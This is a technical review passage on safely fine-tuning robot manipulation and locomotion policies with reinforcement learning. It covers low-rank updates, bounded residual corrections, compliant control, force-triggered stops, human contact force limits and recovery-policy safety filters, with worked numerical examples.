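Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that success on the hardest stage of a screw-driving task rose from 20% to 65%. Training on the Ethernet task took two hours and used only 15 minutes of robot data. The median insertion took 66 steps (about 1.3 seconds), compared with 228 (4.6 seconds) for the original VLA and 146 (2.9 seconds) for human operators.

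The original VLA often touched the port, backed off and tried again. The new policy moved straight to insertion, and when the first try failed, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug, a behaviour that appeared in no demonstration. This helps with an Ethernet plug, but it is also a new way of applying force. A penalty on departures from the old actions therefore still allows much faster motion and different contact.

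### Updating only a few parameters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the network's weights instead of its actions. Take a layer with a weight matrix W₀. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of the matrix. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that for input x the layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{\rho} B A x,$$

where B has ρ columns, A has ρ rows and α sets the scale. The number ρ is the rank. (This B has nothing to do with the bound on a residual policy.) B starts at zero, so the network's initial behaviour is unchanged. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but a rank-1 update has only 512 numbers to train.

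With rank 1, A reduces the input to a single number, and B turns that number into a shift of the layer's output along a direction that is the same for every input. Training sets the direction and how strongly the shift responds to the input. But doubling every entry in B doubles the shift, so rank 1 doesn't limit how large the change can be. Small changes in the early layers can also have large effects on the final action.

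Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) used LoRA in *SLowRL* to fine-tune a simulation-trained policy for a four-legged Unitree Go2. They deliberately started from a fragile policy and counted falls and crashes during training. Two of the three methods they tested also had a safety filter that switches to a recovery policy when the robot is about to tip over.

| Fine-tuning method | Failures while trotting | Failures while jumping |
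|---|---|---|
| All weights, no safety filter | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| All weights, with safety filter | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-1 updates, with safety filter | 0.0 | 2.0 |

These are averages over four runs. The last two rows use the same filter, so the difference between them suggests that restricting the updates reduced failures beyond what the filter achieved. No run used rank-1 updates without the filter, so it isn't known how safe they would be alone. The paper's text also doesn't match these figures, since it gives 27 failures for the middle method on jumping and none for SLowRL. The paper doesn't specify how many of the failures, if any, happened on the real robot.

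SLowRL also reduced jerky commands during training more than updating all the weights did. The average change from one action to the next fell by 88.9% for trotting, compared with 38.9% when updating all the weights, and by 35.7% for jumping, compared with 5.7%. On the real robot, an hour of training with SLowRL improved the average reward for jumping from −19 to −7, while the reward levelled off near −15 when updating all the weights. The paper's headline saving of 46.5% in training time is the average of two results, 38% and 55%, from moving the policy between two simulators.

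Daneshmand and colleagues also tried ranks 2, 4 and 8. None beat rank 1, even after 230 minutes. They take this as a sign that the policy's basic skill was sound and needed one main correction for the new physics. They tested on flat ground and expect stairs or debris to need a higher rank.

Freezing the simulator's critic was too restrictive. The policy never learned a good gait, and the critic's error stayed at 0.2 instead of falling to 0.007. A critic that still estimates values for the old physics keeps pushing policy updates in the wrong direction, however few weights the policy can change.

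*VLA-Precision* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines LoRA with a penalty. It freezes the part of π0.5 that interprets images and instructions, and trains LoRA matrices only in the part that generates motion. The penalty is the average squared difference between the actions of the current policy and those of a frozen policy. Both policies start from the same random noise, so any difference between their actions comes from training.

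They also limit how eagerly the policy follows the critic. Several critics compare the new action with the frozen policy's action, and training uses the lowest estimate of the improvement:

$$\Delta A = \min_k \left[A_k(\text{new}) - A_k(\text{frozen})\right].$$

If three critics estimate improvements of 0.20, 0.15 and −0.05, then ΔA is the lowest, −0.05, and the new action doesn't count as better. Once ΔA is well above a chosen margin, the incentive to raise it further fades, so training does little to push the policy toward very high scores that may be errors.

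When a person overrides a robot's action, the robot never carries it out, so ordinary critic training has no result to correct the value the critic gives that action. The critic could still give a high value to pushing towards a wall after a person has overridden that action a hundred times. VLA-Precision adds a loss that trains the critic to rank the person's action above the one it replaced. Whenever the critic still rates the overridden action above the frozen policy's action, VLA-Precision also compares each new action with the overridden one.

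Su, Shen and colleagues report an average success rate of 98.3% on nine precise chemistry tasks across four robot platforms, after 45.8 minutes of training per task. Their episodes were 1.2 times as fast as those of the VLA baselines and 1.8 times as fast as those of the reinforcement-learning baselines.

### Learning only one stage of a task

Training can also be restricted to a small part of the task. In PARTS, a person watches the starting policy fail and picks the stages that cause most of the failures. For each stage, the person specifies when it begins, which coordinates training may correct and by how much, what counts as success, and how long the attempt may last. Coding agents turn these specifications into ordinary programs that activate the residual policy, check the result and, where possible, reset the scene. Outside the chosen stages, the robot follows the frozen starting policy's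 commands unchanged.

This also speeds up learning. A full attempt lasts 20 to 120 seconds, and a failure at any point loses the reward, but the chosen stages last only 3 to 15 seconds and give their own rewards. On the cable task, success rose from 10 to 19 of 20 trials after 29 minutes of practice at plugging in. In LEGO sorting, the share of bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82% after 17 minutes. On the hardest task, putting two earbuds into a case, success rose fourfold, from about 10% to 40% judging by the reported averages.

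A policy trained on one stage may not generalise if the robot always resets to almost the same position. In the earbud task, the case stayed in the gripper between attempts, so the residual policy could learn a correction that worked only for that grip. Su, Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by periodically training a fresh residual policy on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failed ones. Removing this step lowered success. On their two harder tasks, Xu and colleagues instead moved from practising the hardest stage alone to running the whole task, so that the small policy learned from the positions in which the VLA leaves the robot.

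The later stages can behave differently even when their policy is frozen. If the arm at the bin learns to grip parts by one end, the frozen policy has to carry a part that hangs down further. Commands that used to lift the part clear of the rim could now drag it across the rim. Tests therefore have to cover the whole task, including the frozen stages.

### KinetIQ Ascend: speed steps and a drifting arm

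The company Humanoid gives the most detailed account of late-phase training on production tasks, but the account is self-reported and has not been independently checked. In all three tasks, a two-armed robot started from a policy trained on demonstrations and then practised for several days.

| Task | Robot time | Success before and after | Throughput before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | About 5 days | 60% → 67% of grasp attempts | 291 → 412 rings an hour |
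| Pick a bottle from a tote and hand it to a person | About 3 days | 80% → 98% of episodes | Up 85% |
| Lift a tote with both arms | About 4 days | 77.6% → 98.9% of episodes | 122 → 279 totes an hour |

For totes, the failure rate per attempt fell about twentyfold. The robot also made many more attempts per hour, so failures per hour fell less, from about 35 to 3. The hourly rate is more relevant to the safety of people nearby because it measures how often something goes wrong near them.

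The rewards for ring handling covered only picking the rings from the bin, but Humanoid reports that the robot could still transfer them to the conveyor, even at the higher speed. The bottle policy could still follow an instruction to use a particular arm, which it hadn't practised during this training. Throughput also rose by 40% for snack cans and 13% for small bags, which had appeared in the demonstrations but not in this later training. These results are encouraging but come from particular runs. Humanoid updated the policy that performs all the stages, rather than freezing the untrained ones as PARTS does, so another run could still damage an untrained stage.

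Much of the higher throughput came from playing back the policy's output, a sequence of target hand positions, at a higher rate. In the run that Humanoid describes, the policy earned an average reward of about 0.8 at its original 60 frames a second. At 75 frames, the reward fell to about 0.4 before training brought it back up. It fell and recovered again at 90. In ring handling, grasps failed after each increase because the arm began to pull back before the gripper had closed. Going straight from 60 to 90 lowered performance so far that training could not reliably restore it.

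Each speed increase temporarily makes a good policy fail more often. If the reward roughly equals the success rate, the move to 75 frames per second raised failures from 20% to 60% of attempts. A collision at 75 frames per second would have about 1.6 times the energy of one at 60, and a collision at 90 about 2.3 times. Most failures were probably missed grasps rather than collisions, but it would still be sensible to clear the area after each speed increase, as in early training. Per-frame limits also need adjusting, because a correction of 5 mm per frame allows 30 cm/s at 60 frames per second and 45 cm/s at 90.

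In long runs, joints that weren't doing the task slowly drifted. This could happen to the torso or to an arm that should have stayed still. The cause was the way the policy joins its movements together. It predicts two seconds of motion, but the robot executes only the first 200 milliseconds before switching to a new prediction. To avoid a jerk at the switch, the policy receives a prefix, which is the part of the old plan that will run while it computes the new one. During imitation learning, the policy learned to copy the prefix and continue smoothly from it.

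Reinforcement learning rewarded only the actions the robot executed, so nothing kept the copying accurate. Each new prefix came from a slightly wrong prediction and made the next prediction worse. In a hypothetical case, an error of 0.1 mm at each of five switches a second would add up to 30 mm in a minute. Eventually the inputs were unlike anything in the training data, the joints began to oscillate and training broke down.

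Humanoid fixed this by adding a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda_V L_V + \lambda_{\text{pref}} L_{\text{prefix}}.$$

L_PPO trains the policy on the reward, and L_V trains the critic. The new term, L_prefix, penalises any failure to reproduce the prefix, and it applies to every prediction, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The arm stayed in place with L_prefix, whereas in the run without it, the error in reproducing the prefix peaked where the arm had drifted most.

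A success rate would not reveal this problem until late, because the working arm can keep picking up bottles while the other swings slowly towards a person. Humanoid runs a frozen copy of the starting policy as a comparison, but describes no penalty for moving away from it. Such a penalty would probably have limited the drift if it covered every joint. A mask like the one in PARTS would prevent the learned correction from moving the idle arm, so the arm would stay still as long as the frozen policy held it still.

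### How tight the limits should be

If the limits are too tight, the policy can't learn what it needs. Suppose the small LEGO bricks required the gripper to close by an extra 0.3 on its scale. With a bound of ±0.1, the robot would keep dropping them no matter how long it trained. Looser limits let the policy learn more, but also let it drift and forget. The cable task allows a rough comparison, since all the methods started from the same policy and the four that involved training had equal robot time.

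| Method | What training can change | Successes in 20 trials | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Nothing | 10 | 35.8 s |
| DSRL | The random noise fed into the frozen VLA | 13 | 21.0 s |
| RL Token | A small policy that takes over for plugging in | 14 | 24.0 s |
| PARTS | A bounded correction while plugging in | 19 | 20.1 s |
| EXPO-FT | The VLA's main network and a small editing policy | 4 | 41.1 s |

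DSRL limits the policy especially tightly. A VLA of this kind turns random noise into a movement, and DSRL learns only which noise to feed in, so the robot never makes a movement that the frozen VLA couldn't have produced. This keeps learning stable, but the best movement the VLA can produce may not be good enough. On Xu and colleagues' Ethernet task, DSRL reached about the same success rate as RL Token but gained much less speed. On the cable task, it was almost as fast as PARTS. How much the limit reduces performance therefore depends on whether the VLA can already produce a good movement.

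The table doesn't show that a bounded correction is better than a penalty. PARTS also focused its practice on plugging in and retrained in its own way, and its developers ran all the comparisons. They built their own version of RL Token from the paper because there was no official code, and left out its optional human corrections. With 20 trials each, the differences between DSRL, RL Token and the starting policy could be due to chance.

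Su, Shen and colleagues raise the different objection that RL Token keeps everything the robot learns in a separate small policy, so the improvements never become part of the VLA and the robot has to switch between the two. Their method uses LoRA to put the improvements into the VLA. But a separate module is easy to remove. If a residual policy starts to behave badly, an engineer can set its output to zero and get the old policy's commands back at once. LoRA is just as easy to remove as long as the added matrices stay separate from the original weights.

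An engineer can choose a bound by starting with a tight one and recording how often the correction reaches it. If this happens on 1% of steps, a looser bound would probably add little. If it happens on half of the steps and the task still fails, the bound may be too tight, although a critic that overestimates values would produce the same pattern. The next step is to loosen the bound slightly for one coordinate and check contact force and distance to the wall before loosening it again.

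The training data can also limit how far fine-tuning changes the policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a group of up to 96 robots that fine-tuned a shared policy only on actions from their own successful attempts. The method used failed attempts to find similar moments in successful ones, then trained the policy on those moments more often. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, with 120 trials per policy on two robots that had supplied no training data. As in π*0.6's training, the policy can copy only recorded actions. An attempt that scrapes the wall but still packs the phone would count as a success, so somebody has to remove unsafe successes from the data before fine-tuning.

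### Stable learning and accidents

Most of this evidence concerns stable learning, meaning that success stays high, old skills survive and training doesn't collapse. Stable learning should prevent some accidents, because a policy that forgets how to grip will drop parts. But it can still produce a dangerous habit. If the arm learns to press harder because that gets the plug in sooner, its success rate and speed improve while the contact force rises.

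PARTS and RL Token have no published accident counts. The extra failures that Xu and colleagues saw in training were failed insertions, which may have been harmless. VLA-Precision's main results are success rates, times and computing efficiency. The decline in Humanoid's force-triggered stops can't be attributed to a limit on how far the policy could change, because training also ended every episode in which a stop occurred. SLowRL's data on falls are the most direct evidence that restricting fine-tuning reduces accidents, but they come from one type of robot with a recovery policy ready to take over.

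An engineer could measure this on an arm with little extra work by alternating between the starting policy and the fine-tuned one on the same bin, and recording each policy's highest wrist force, smallest distance to the wall and number of safety stops per hour. If success rises from 90% to 98% while the typical peak force goes from 20 N to 35 N, the policy has become more reliable but also more dangerous, even though it has not crossed the 40 N limit for a hard contact.

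## Compliant control and force-triggered stops

The controller that turns the policy's commands into motor torques partly determines how hard the arm presses. An ordinary position controller drives the arm to close any distance from its target, so if the policy sets a target inside a table, the arm keeps pushing until the table gives way or the motors reach their limit. A compliant controller lets the arm yield when something pushes back, so the same mistake produces less force.

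### An arm that behaves like a spring

Most compliant arms use impedance control, which makes the gripper behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to the target. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024), in *SRL-VIC*, use a standard form:

$$F = K(x_d - x) + D(\dot{x}_d - \dot{x}).$$

Here x_d is the target position, x is the actual position, and the dots denote velocities. The stiffness K sets how strongly the spring pulls, and D sets how strongly the damper resists bouncing. The controller cancels the arm's weight separately.

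If the policy misjudges the height of a table and sets a target 20 mm below its surface, the gripper comes to rest on the table. The velocities are then zero, so only the spring term remains. The gripper presses with 20 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and with 100 N at 5,000 N/m.

The force grows as the target moves deeper into the table, so low stiffness alone doesn't limit it. The engineer can limit it by capping the distance between the target and the gripper's actual position. A cap of 30 mm limits the static force to 30 N at 1,000 N/m, or 150 N at 5,000 N/m. The cap has to use the gripper's measured position. If each command instead moved the previous target down by another 5 mm, ten commands a second would put the target 100 mm below the surface after two seconds. Even at 1,000 N/m, the arm would then press with 100 N.

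### What compliance can't soften

These figures apply once the arm has come to rest. When a moving gripper hits something, its kinetic energy first compresses the surfaces that touch. Setting ½mv² equal to the energy stored in that compression, ½kx², gives a peak force of

$$F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{km},$$

where v is the speed, m is the moving mass and k is the stiffness of the contact, not of the controller. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, used this model to plan impact tests on volunteers. They call it a considerable simplification, because real tissue stiffens as it compresses and also absorbs energy, but note that other researchers found its estimates good.

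A gripper moving at 0.25 m/s with 4 kg of moving mass exerts a peak force of about 137 N when it hits a rigidly fixed object with a contact stiffness of 75,000 N/m. The mass and speed are assumptions. The stiffness comes from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, which prescribes a spring of that stiffness to imitate a hand in contact tests.

The force peaks after about 11 milliseconds, when the gripper has moved only 1.8 mm into the contact. Over that distance, a controller stiffness of 1,000 N/m changes the spring force by less than 2 N, so making the controller softer would hardly reduce the impact. Halving the speed would halve the peak. Padding that lowered the contact stiffness to 7,500 N/m would reduce the peak to about 43 N. Playing the motion back 1.5 times as fast, as Humanoid did in its late-phase training, would raise the peak to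 about 205 N.

The peak is also lower if the object can move away. For a free hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg, the formula uses the combined mass 4 × 0.6/(4 + 0.6), or 0.52 kg, and the peak falls to about 49 N. A hand trapped against the bin wall takes the full 137 N, followed by whatever force the controller keeps applying.

Compliance also fails when a joint runs out of travel. Humanoid explains that the arm can yield only within its joints' range of motion. If an unexpected push forces the elbow to its end stop, the load passes directly into the structure. A stiffer controller would keep the joint farther from the stop, but it would absorb less of every contact. Tuning the stiffness for each task helps only with anticipated contacts.

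### The force stop in KinetIQ Ascend

For this reason, Humanoid added a second safeguard that doesn't depend on compliance. A sensor measures force and torque at the wrist, and the robot stops as soon as the force exceeds a threshold. The system then quickly pulls the arm back by replaying the most recent commands in reverse, which Humanoid compares to a pain reflex.

The reversal matters because stopping may not remove the force. Suppose the target moves down at 5 cm/s after the gripper has touched the table. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the force rises by 50 N every second and crosses a threshold of 25 N after half a second, when the target is 25 mm below the surface. If the robot froze the target there, the gripper would keep pressing with 25 N. Replaying the commands backwards at twice the speed returns the target to the surface in a quarter of a second.

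Replay also needs no camera or motion planner, because the arm has just come along the same path. But the path may no longer be clear. A technician could have reached in behind the gripper, or the part in its fingers could catch on the rim on the way out. Keeping the replay short limits this risk, but it still has to be long enough to release the contact.

A force-triggered stop comes too late to prevent the first impact. In the 137 N example, the force passes 60 N after about 3 milliseconds and peaks 8 milliseconds later. Even if the controller reacted instantly, an arm that brakes at 5 m/s² would need 50 milliseconds to stop from 0.25 m/s. The stop therefore mainly limits the force and duration of the pushing after the impact, which causes most of the danger when something is trapped or jammed.

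During training, each stop also ends the episode, which teaches the policy to avoid the contacts that trigger stops. Humanoid argues that imitation can't teach this, because the robot shouldn't copy demonstrations that use excessive force, and a policy trained only on gentle ones can at best react to a force once it occurs. Reinforcement learning can change the approach that led to the force.

But the stop doesn't train the policy to keep forces well below the threshold. If the stop triggers at 80 N and pressing at 75 N inserts the part sooner than pressing more gently, training favours 75 N. The separate cost on contacts above 40 N in the bin example would discourage this.

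Humanoid reports that the reflex triggered "less and less often" over a run and shows the trend in a chart. The text doesn't give the number of stops, their rate or the force threshold, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. It also isn't clear whether stops became rarer per hour or only per attempt, which matters because training made the robot faster.

The number of stops would also depend on conditions such as how the parts lie in the bin. Humanoid already runs its frozen comparison policy in about 10% of episodes, so it could publish the stops per hour for both policies over the same days, along with the force threshold. That would show how much the training helped.

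### Letting the policy choose the stiffness

A single stiffness rarely suits a whole task. The arm at the bin, for example, should be soft while it feels for the part and stiffer when it lifts. Variable impedance control changes the stiffness during the task, and a policy can learn to set it.

Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2024 on a task modelled on laying cables inside walls. A simulated Franka arm had to push a peg 30 mm wide through a maze channel 50 mm wide, partly blocked by heavy balls. It had no camera and could find its way only by touching the walls. The policy chose a movement of up to 30 mm along each of two axes, and a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m for each. Excessive force ended the episode. A learned safety critic also predicted risky actions and handed control to a recovery policy.

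The version with a fixed stiffness of 300 N/m pushed with only 9 N for a 30 mm movement along one axis. It exceeded the force limit least often but got stuck at the balls. The version that learned its stiffness could push with up to 30 N and completed the maze most often. It exceeded the limit less often than a version fixed at 1,000 N/m but took slightly longer to finish. It became stiff in the direction of travel and stayed soft sideways, so it could push a ball forward without pressing hard against the walls.

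The finished policy completed all 100 simulated tests without exceeding the force limit. On a real arm, it succeeded in 4 of 5 trials and got stuck in the other. Zhang and colleagues then retrained it in simulation with noise added to the sensor readings, and it succeeded in all 6 trials. In one new maze, it failed to find the exit but stayed within the limit. The trials show that a finished policy can adjust stiffness on hardware, but because all the learning took place in simulation, they don't show whether an arm can safely learn to do so on hardware.

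Changing the stiffness during contact creates another hazard. If an obstacle holds the gripper 30 mm from its target, the virtual spring stores 0.135 joules at 300 N/m. Raising the stiffness to 1,000 N/m increases this to 0.45 joules, even though the gripper hasn't moved. If the obstacle then gives way and nothing dissipates the energy, a 4 kg gripper could reach about 0.47 m/s instead of 0.26 m/s.

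One remedy is a passive controller, which cannot release more energy than it has stored or received. The doctoral thesis *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026) uses this principle both to train the policy and to keep contact stable when the policy runs on the robot. The thesis also presents Bresa, which learns safety separately from the task and uses a fast safety critic to intervene.

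Two other methods in the thesis use a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to set the controller's stiffness and damping. OmniVIC gives the model relevant examples from earlier contacts, and CompliantVLA-adaptor adds compliant control to an existing VLA. Zhang reports fewer unsafe forces across the thesis's methods. Unlike a force sensor, a camera can help identify thin glass before the robot touches it. But the model could mistake glass for metal, so the engineer still needs a fixed upper limit on stiffness and a force stop that doesn't depend on the model.

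There is much less evidence for learned stiffness on humanoids. Humanoid describes active compliance on its two-armed robot, but not a policy that learns stiffness. A legged humanoid would also have to keep its balance while pushing. Suppose it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 10 cm from the edge of its feet. If it stands still, a horizontal reaction force of about 59 N at a height of 1 m is enough to tip it over that edge. A stiffness that is reasonable for an arm bolted to a table could therefore make a walking robot fall.

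### Force limits for contact with people

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, sets limits on contact between industrial robots and the people who work beside them. It has separate limits for lasting contact, such as a hand clamped in a gripper, and for brief impacts in which the body part can move away. The table shows its force limits as DGUV reproduces them, next to the pain thresholds that Behrens and colleagues later measured with a blunt contact surface.

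| Body region | Limit, clamping | Limit, brief impact | Measured pain, clamping | Measured pain, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 120–160 N | 250–390 N |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N | 100 N | 170–180 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 60–80 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 60 N | 90 N |
| Face | 65 N | None given | 40 N | 70 N |

DGUV took the force limits from a review of 180 publications. These limits mark where very slight injuries begin, meaning those below level 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The specification's pressure limits come from a study of 100 people and mark where pressure starts to hurt. Each pressure limit is the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, so three-quarters of the people in the study felt some pain at or below it.

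Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people, increasing the load until each person felt slight pain. The ranges in the table cover different points within a body region and also use the 75th percentile, for a workforce that is 70% male. The results for hands are close to the old limits, but pain in the chest and abdomen began at roughly half the permitted force. This is a problem because, according to Behrens and colleagues, the specification doesn't allow contact beyond the onset of pain. They describe most of its limits as preliminary. They used a 30 mm foam disc as their blunt surface, so their values don't apply directly to every robot surface.

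Lower limits also make robots slower, and Behrens and colleagues ask whether pain is too strict a standard. They cite early studies in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the force that first caused pain, and none of their own tests injured anyone.

An arm has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. Clamping the back of a hand with 100 N meets the 140 N force limit, but if the edge of the gripper touches only 0.5 cm², the average pressure is 200 N/cm², which exceeds the lowest pressure limit there, 190 N/cm². Lowering the stiffness or rounding the edge would fix this. The 137 N impact on the fixed hand has to meet the 280 N limit for brief contact, but if the arm keeps pushing, the remaining force has to meet the 140 N clamping limit.

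ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-2, incorporates most of the 2016 specification. It includes the contact limits as guidance in an informative annex. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can qualify as collaborative. A compliant arm can still be dangerous if, for example, its gripper holds a knife. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the edition includes both force and pressure limits, and a reduced-speed function capped at 250 mm/s. Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers who follow the standard have been presumed to meet the EU safety requirements it covers.

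New installations should use the values from the 2025 edition, not the 2016 ones. These values may change again, since DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a project on biomechanical thresholds that began in June 2025. The standard covers only adult workers in workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It would not cover Humanoid's bottle task, in which the robot hands an item to a person, if that person were a customer in a shop.

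DGUV's test rules require the tester to ignore any limit on force or speed that isn't a designated safety function. The tester therefore can't count a policy having learned to press gently, or an ordinary software stop that an engineer might add for training. DGUV also wants the layout to keep the robot away from people's heads altogether. An 80 N stop that protects the gripper at the bin would allow more force than the 65 N limit for a face.

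### Setting the stiffness and the threshold

A soft arm is less precise. With 5 N of friction, the gripper stops 5 mm short of its target at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, but only 1 mm short at 5,000 N/m. A soft arm also reacts more slowly. With 4 kg of moving mass and typical damping, it settles at a new target in about 0.65 seconds at 300 N/m, 0.36 seconds at 1,000 N/m and 0.16 seconds at 5,000 N/m. A policy that sends ten commands a second would send six more before the arm at 300 N/m had settled.

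When a plug needs to be within 1 mm of its socket, the arm often needs to be stiff in only some directions. The controller can hold the plug's angle firmly and let it slide sideways into the socket, much as the policy in SRL-VIC stayed stiff along the channel and soft across it. If a task needs 5,000 N/m in every direction, capping the gap between target and actual position at 6 mm limits the static force to 30 N, though the arm then has little force to overcome a jam.

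Setting the stop threshold involves a similar compromise. Suppose the peak force in a successful lift is normally distributed, with a mean of 25 N and a standard deviation of 8 N. At 240 attempts an hour, a threshold of 40 N would stop about 3% of good attempts, or about seven an hour. A threshold of 50 N would cause a false stop about once every five hours.

Frequent false stops waste time, and because each one ends a training episode, the policy learns to avoid contact that the task requires. Tired operators may also raise the threshold until the stops go away, which lets real jams last longer. Raising the threshold by 10 N delays the stop by 40 milliseconds in a stiff arm whose force rises by 250 N per second, and by 200 milliseconds in the softer arm, whose force rises by 50 N per second.

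The softer arm may never trigger the stop. With a 30 mm cap and a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the static force can't exceed 30 N, so a 40 N threshold would never detect a jam where the arm presses steadily. An engineer can cover this case with a second, lower threshold for sustained force, such as 25 N for half a second.

Some force readings at the wrist don't come from contact. If the gripper and part beyond the sensor have a mass of 3 kg together, accelerating them at 5 m/s² adds 15 N. A threshold that works at low speed can therefore trip without contact once fine-tuning makes the arm faster. Subtracting the expected weight and acceleration forces reduces the error, but this requires the mass of each part. The sensor also misses contacts above the wrist, so if the elbow pins someone against a wall, it may register almost no force. Detecting contact on the rest of the arm requires torque sensors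 in the joints or a touch-sensitive skin.

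## Handing control to a recovery policy

A recovery policy takes over before harm happens, whereas a force stop can only react to a contact that has already begun. Such a system needs a predictor that estimates how dangerous the next action is, a rule for choosing which controller acts, and a second controller that can bring the robot back to safety. In early training, a person with a hand-held controller does all three jobs, but a program can check every command before the robot carries it out.

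Suppose the policy at the bin is driving the gripper towards the wall. The predictor estimates a 40% chance of a collision and the rule allows 10%, so the recovery policy brakes, moves the gripper back to the middle of the bin and returns control. The attempt then continues. The recovery policy may stay in control for many steps, unlike a safety filter that corrects a single action.

### Learning to recognise danger

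Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained two policies side by side. The task policy tries only to earn reward, and the recovery policy tries only to avoid violations. A safety critic decides between them. It estimates

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k}\, c_{t+k}\right],$$

where c is 1 in a state that breaks a limit and 0 in any other state. An episode ends at its first violation, so the sum is a discounted probability of breaking the limit. If the task policy proposes an action with a Q_risk above a chosen threshold, the recovery policy acts instead, and it learns to pick the actions with the lowest Q_risk.

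The discount factor, γ_risk, determines how early the recovery policy takes over. Suppose the gripper is moving at 1 m/s towards a certain collision, with ten commands a second and a threshold of 0.3. With γ_risk = 0.9, the critic's estimate passes the threshold 11 steps before the collision (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31), when the gripper is 1.1 m away. With γ_risk = 0.5, it passes the threshold only one step before, at 10 cm, which leaves no margin because the gripper in the earlier braking example needs 10 cm to stop.

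The critic needs examples of violations before online learning starts. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected them by deliberately steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task of pulling one block from among others without toppling any, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, though the main experiments used 20,000. Skipping this preparation hurt performance much more than freezing the critic and the recovery policy once online learning began. For the arm at the bin, an engineer could record collisions at speeds too low to cause damage, but the critic would then have to generalise to faster collisions.

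The hardware test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive and delicate arms. The robot had to bring the tip of one arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, guided by an overhead camera. Over three runs, the method's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method. Some of that difference may come from more successes, so violations didn't necessarily fall by two-thirds.

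In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't get the robot out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the same warning could call a human supervisor. That might work for a slow surgical instrument, but not for a fast arm.

### Deciding when to hand control back

Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2022) replaced the learned critic with physical rules for a four-legged robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*. They argue that Recovery RL's critic gives inaccurate risk estimates for the policy being trained because it first learns from a different policy that seeks out violations. It can then overestimate the risk, which blocks exploration, or underestimate it, which lets the robot fall.

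The recovery policy takes over from the learning policy when the robot enters a "safety trigger set", for example because its body is too low and tilts too far. If the recovery policy returns control as soon as the robot leaves this set, the two policies can keep swapping control without the robot learning much. With a trigger at 15 degrees of tilt, the recovery policy might bring the robot back to 14.9 degrees, and the learning policy might then tip it to 15.1.

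Yang and colleagues use a simplified model of the robot's motion to predict which states the learning policy would reach over the next few steps. The recovery policy returns control only if every predicted state lies outside the trigger set. This check runs only after a takeover, so the learning policy can still explore close to the limit. Each step under the recovery policy subtracts 1 from the reward, which trains the learning policy to avoid takeovers.

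In *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), a real robot using this method didn't fall at all while learning to walk with less energy or with its feet close together. It fell four times while learning to balance on two diagonally opposite legs. Training took 115 minutes in total and improved energy efficiency by 34%. After each attempt at balancing, the robot walked back to its starting position, so nobody had to reset it.

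The recovery policy's share of control fell from 20% to almost zero in the energy task, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% in the balancing task. The learning policy improved at balancing, from one two-legged jump to as many as four, but the recovery policy still had to take over often.

These results came from a favourable set-up. The learning policy chose only step timing and foot placement, and a conventional controller computed the motor torques, so even an untrained policy produced fairly orderly steps. The balancing policy had also trained in simulation first. The engineers adjusted the trigger set beforehand by running a random policy on the real robot, and any falls during that work would be in addition to the four.

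### SOOPER: staying within a budget

A robot can stay out of a trigger set and still accumulate many small costs over an attempt. SOOPER, the method Wendl and colleagues used for their race car, limits the total cost per attempt. Its backup is a cautious policy, trained in simulation or on recorded data to meet the cost limit even if the robot behaves somewhat differently than expected. For the car, this policy takes a safer but less rewarding route around the tyres.

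SOOPER predicts danger with an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each predict what an action will do. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to disagree where they have little, so the spread of their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. SOOPER adds this uncertainty to the predicted cost:

$$Q_c(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k}\left(c_{t+k} + \lambda\,\sigma_{t+k}\right)\right].$$

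Here c is the safety cost, σ is the disagreement between the networks and λ is the weight on that disagreement. The estimate assumes that the robot takes the learning policy's action now and follows the cautious policy from then on. The cautious policy takes over when

$$C_t + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) \ge d,$$

where C_t is the discounted cost so far and d is the budget for the whole attempt. Every action that passes this check should therefore leave the cautious policy enough budget to finish the attempt.

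Suppose the budget is 1.0, the cost so far is 0.4, the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot has taken one step. The networks predict a further cost of 0.3, and λ is 2. If their disagreement along the predicted path adds up to 0.1, the pessimistic future cost is 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the learning policy acts. If the predicted cost is still 0.3 but the disagreement adds up to 0.2, the pessimistic cost is 0.7 and the total is 1.03, so the cautious policy acts.

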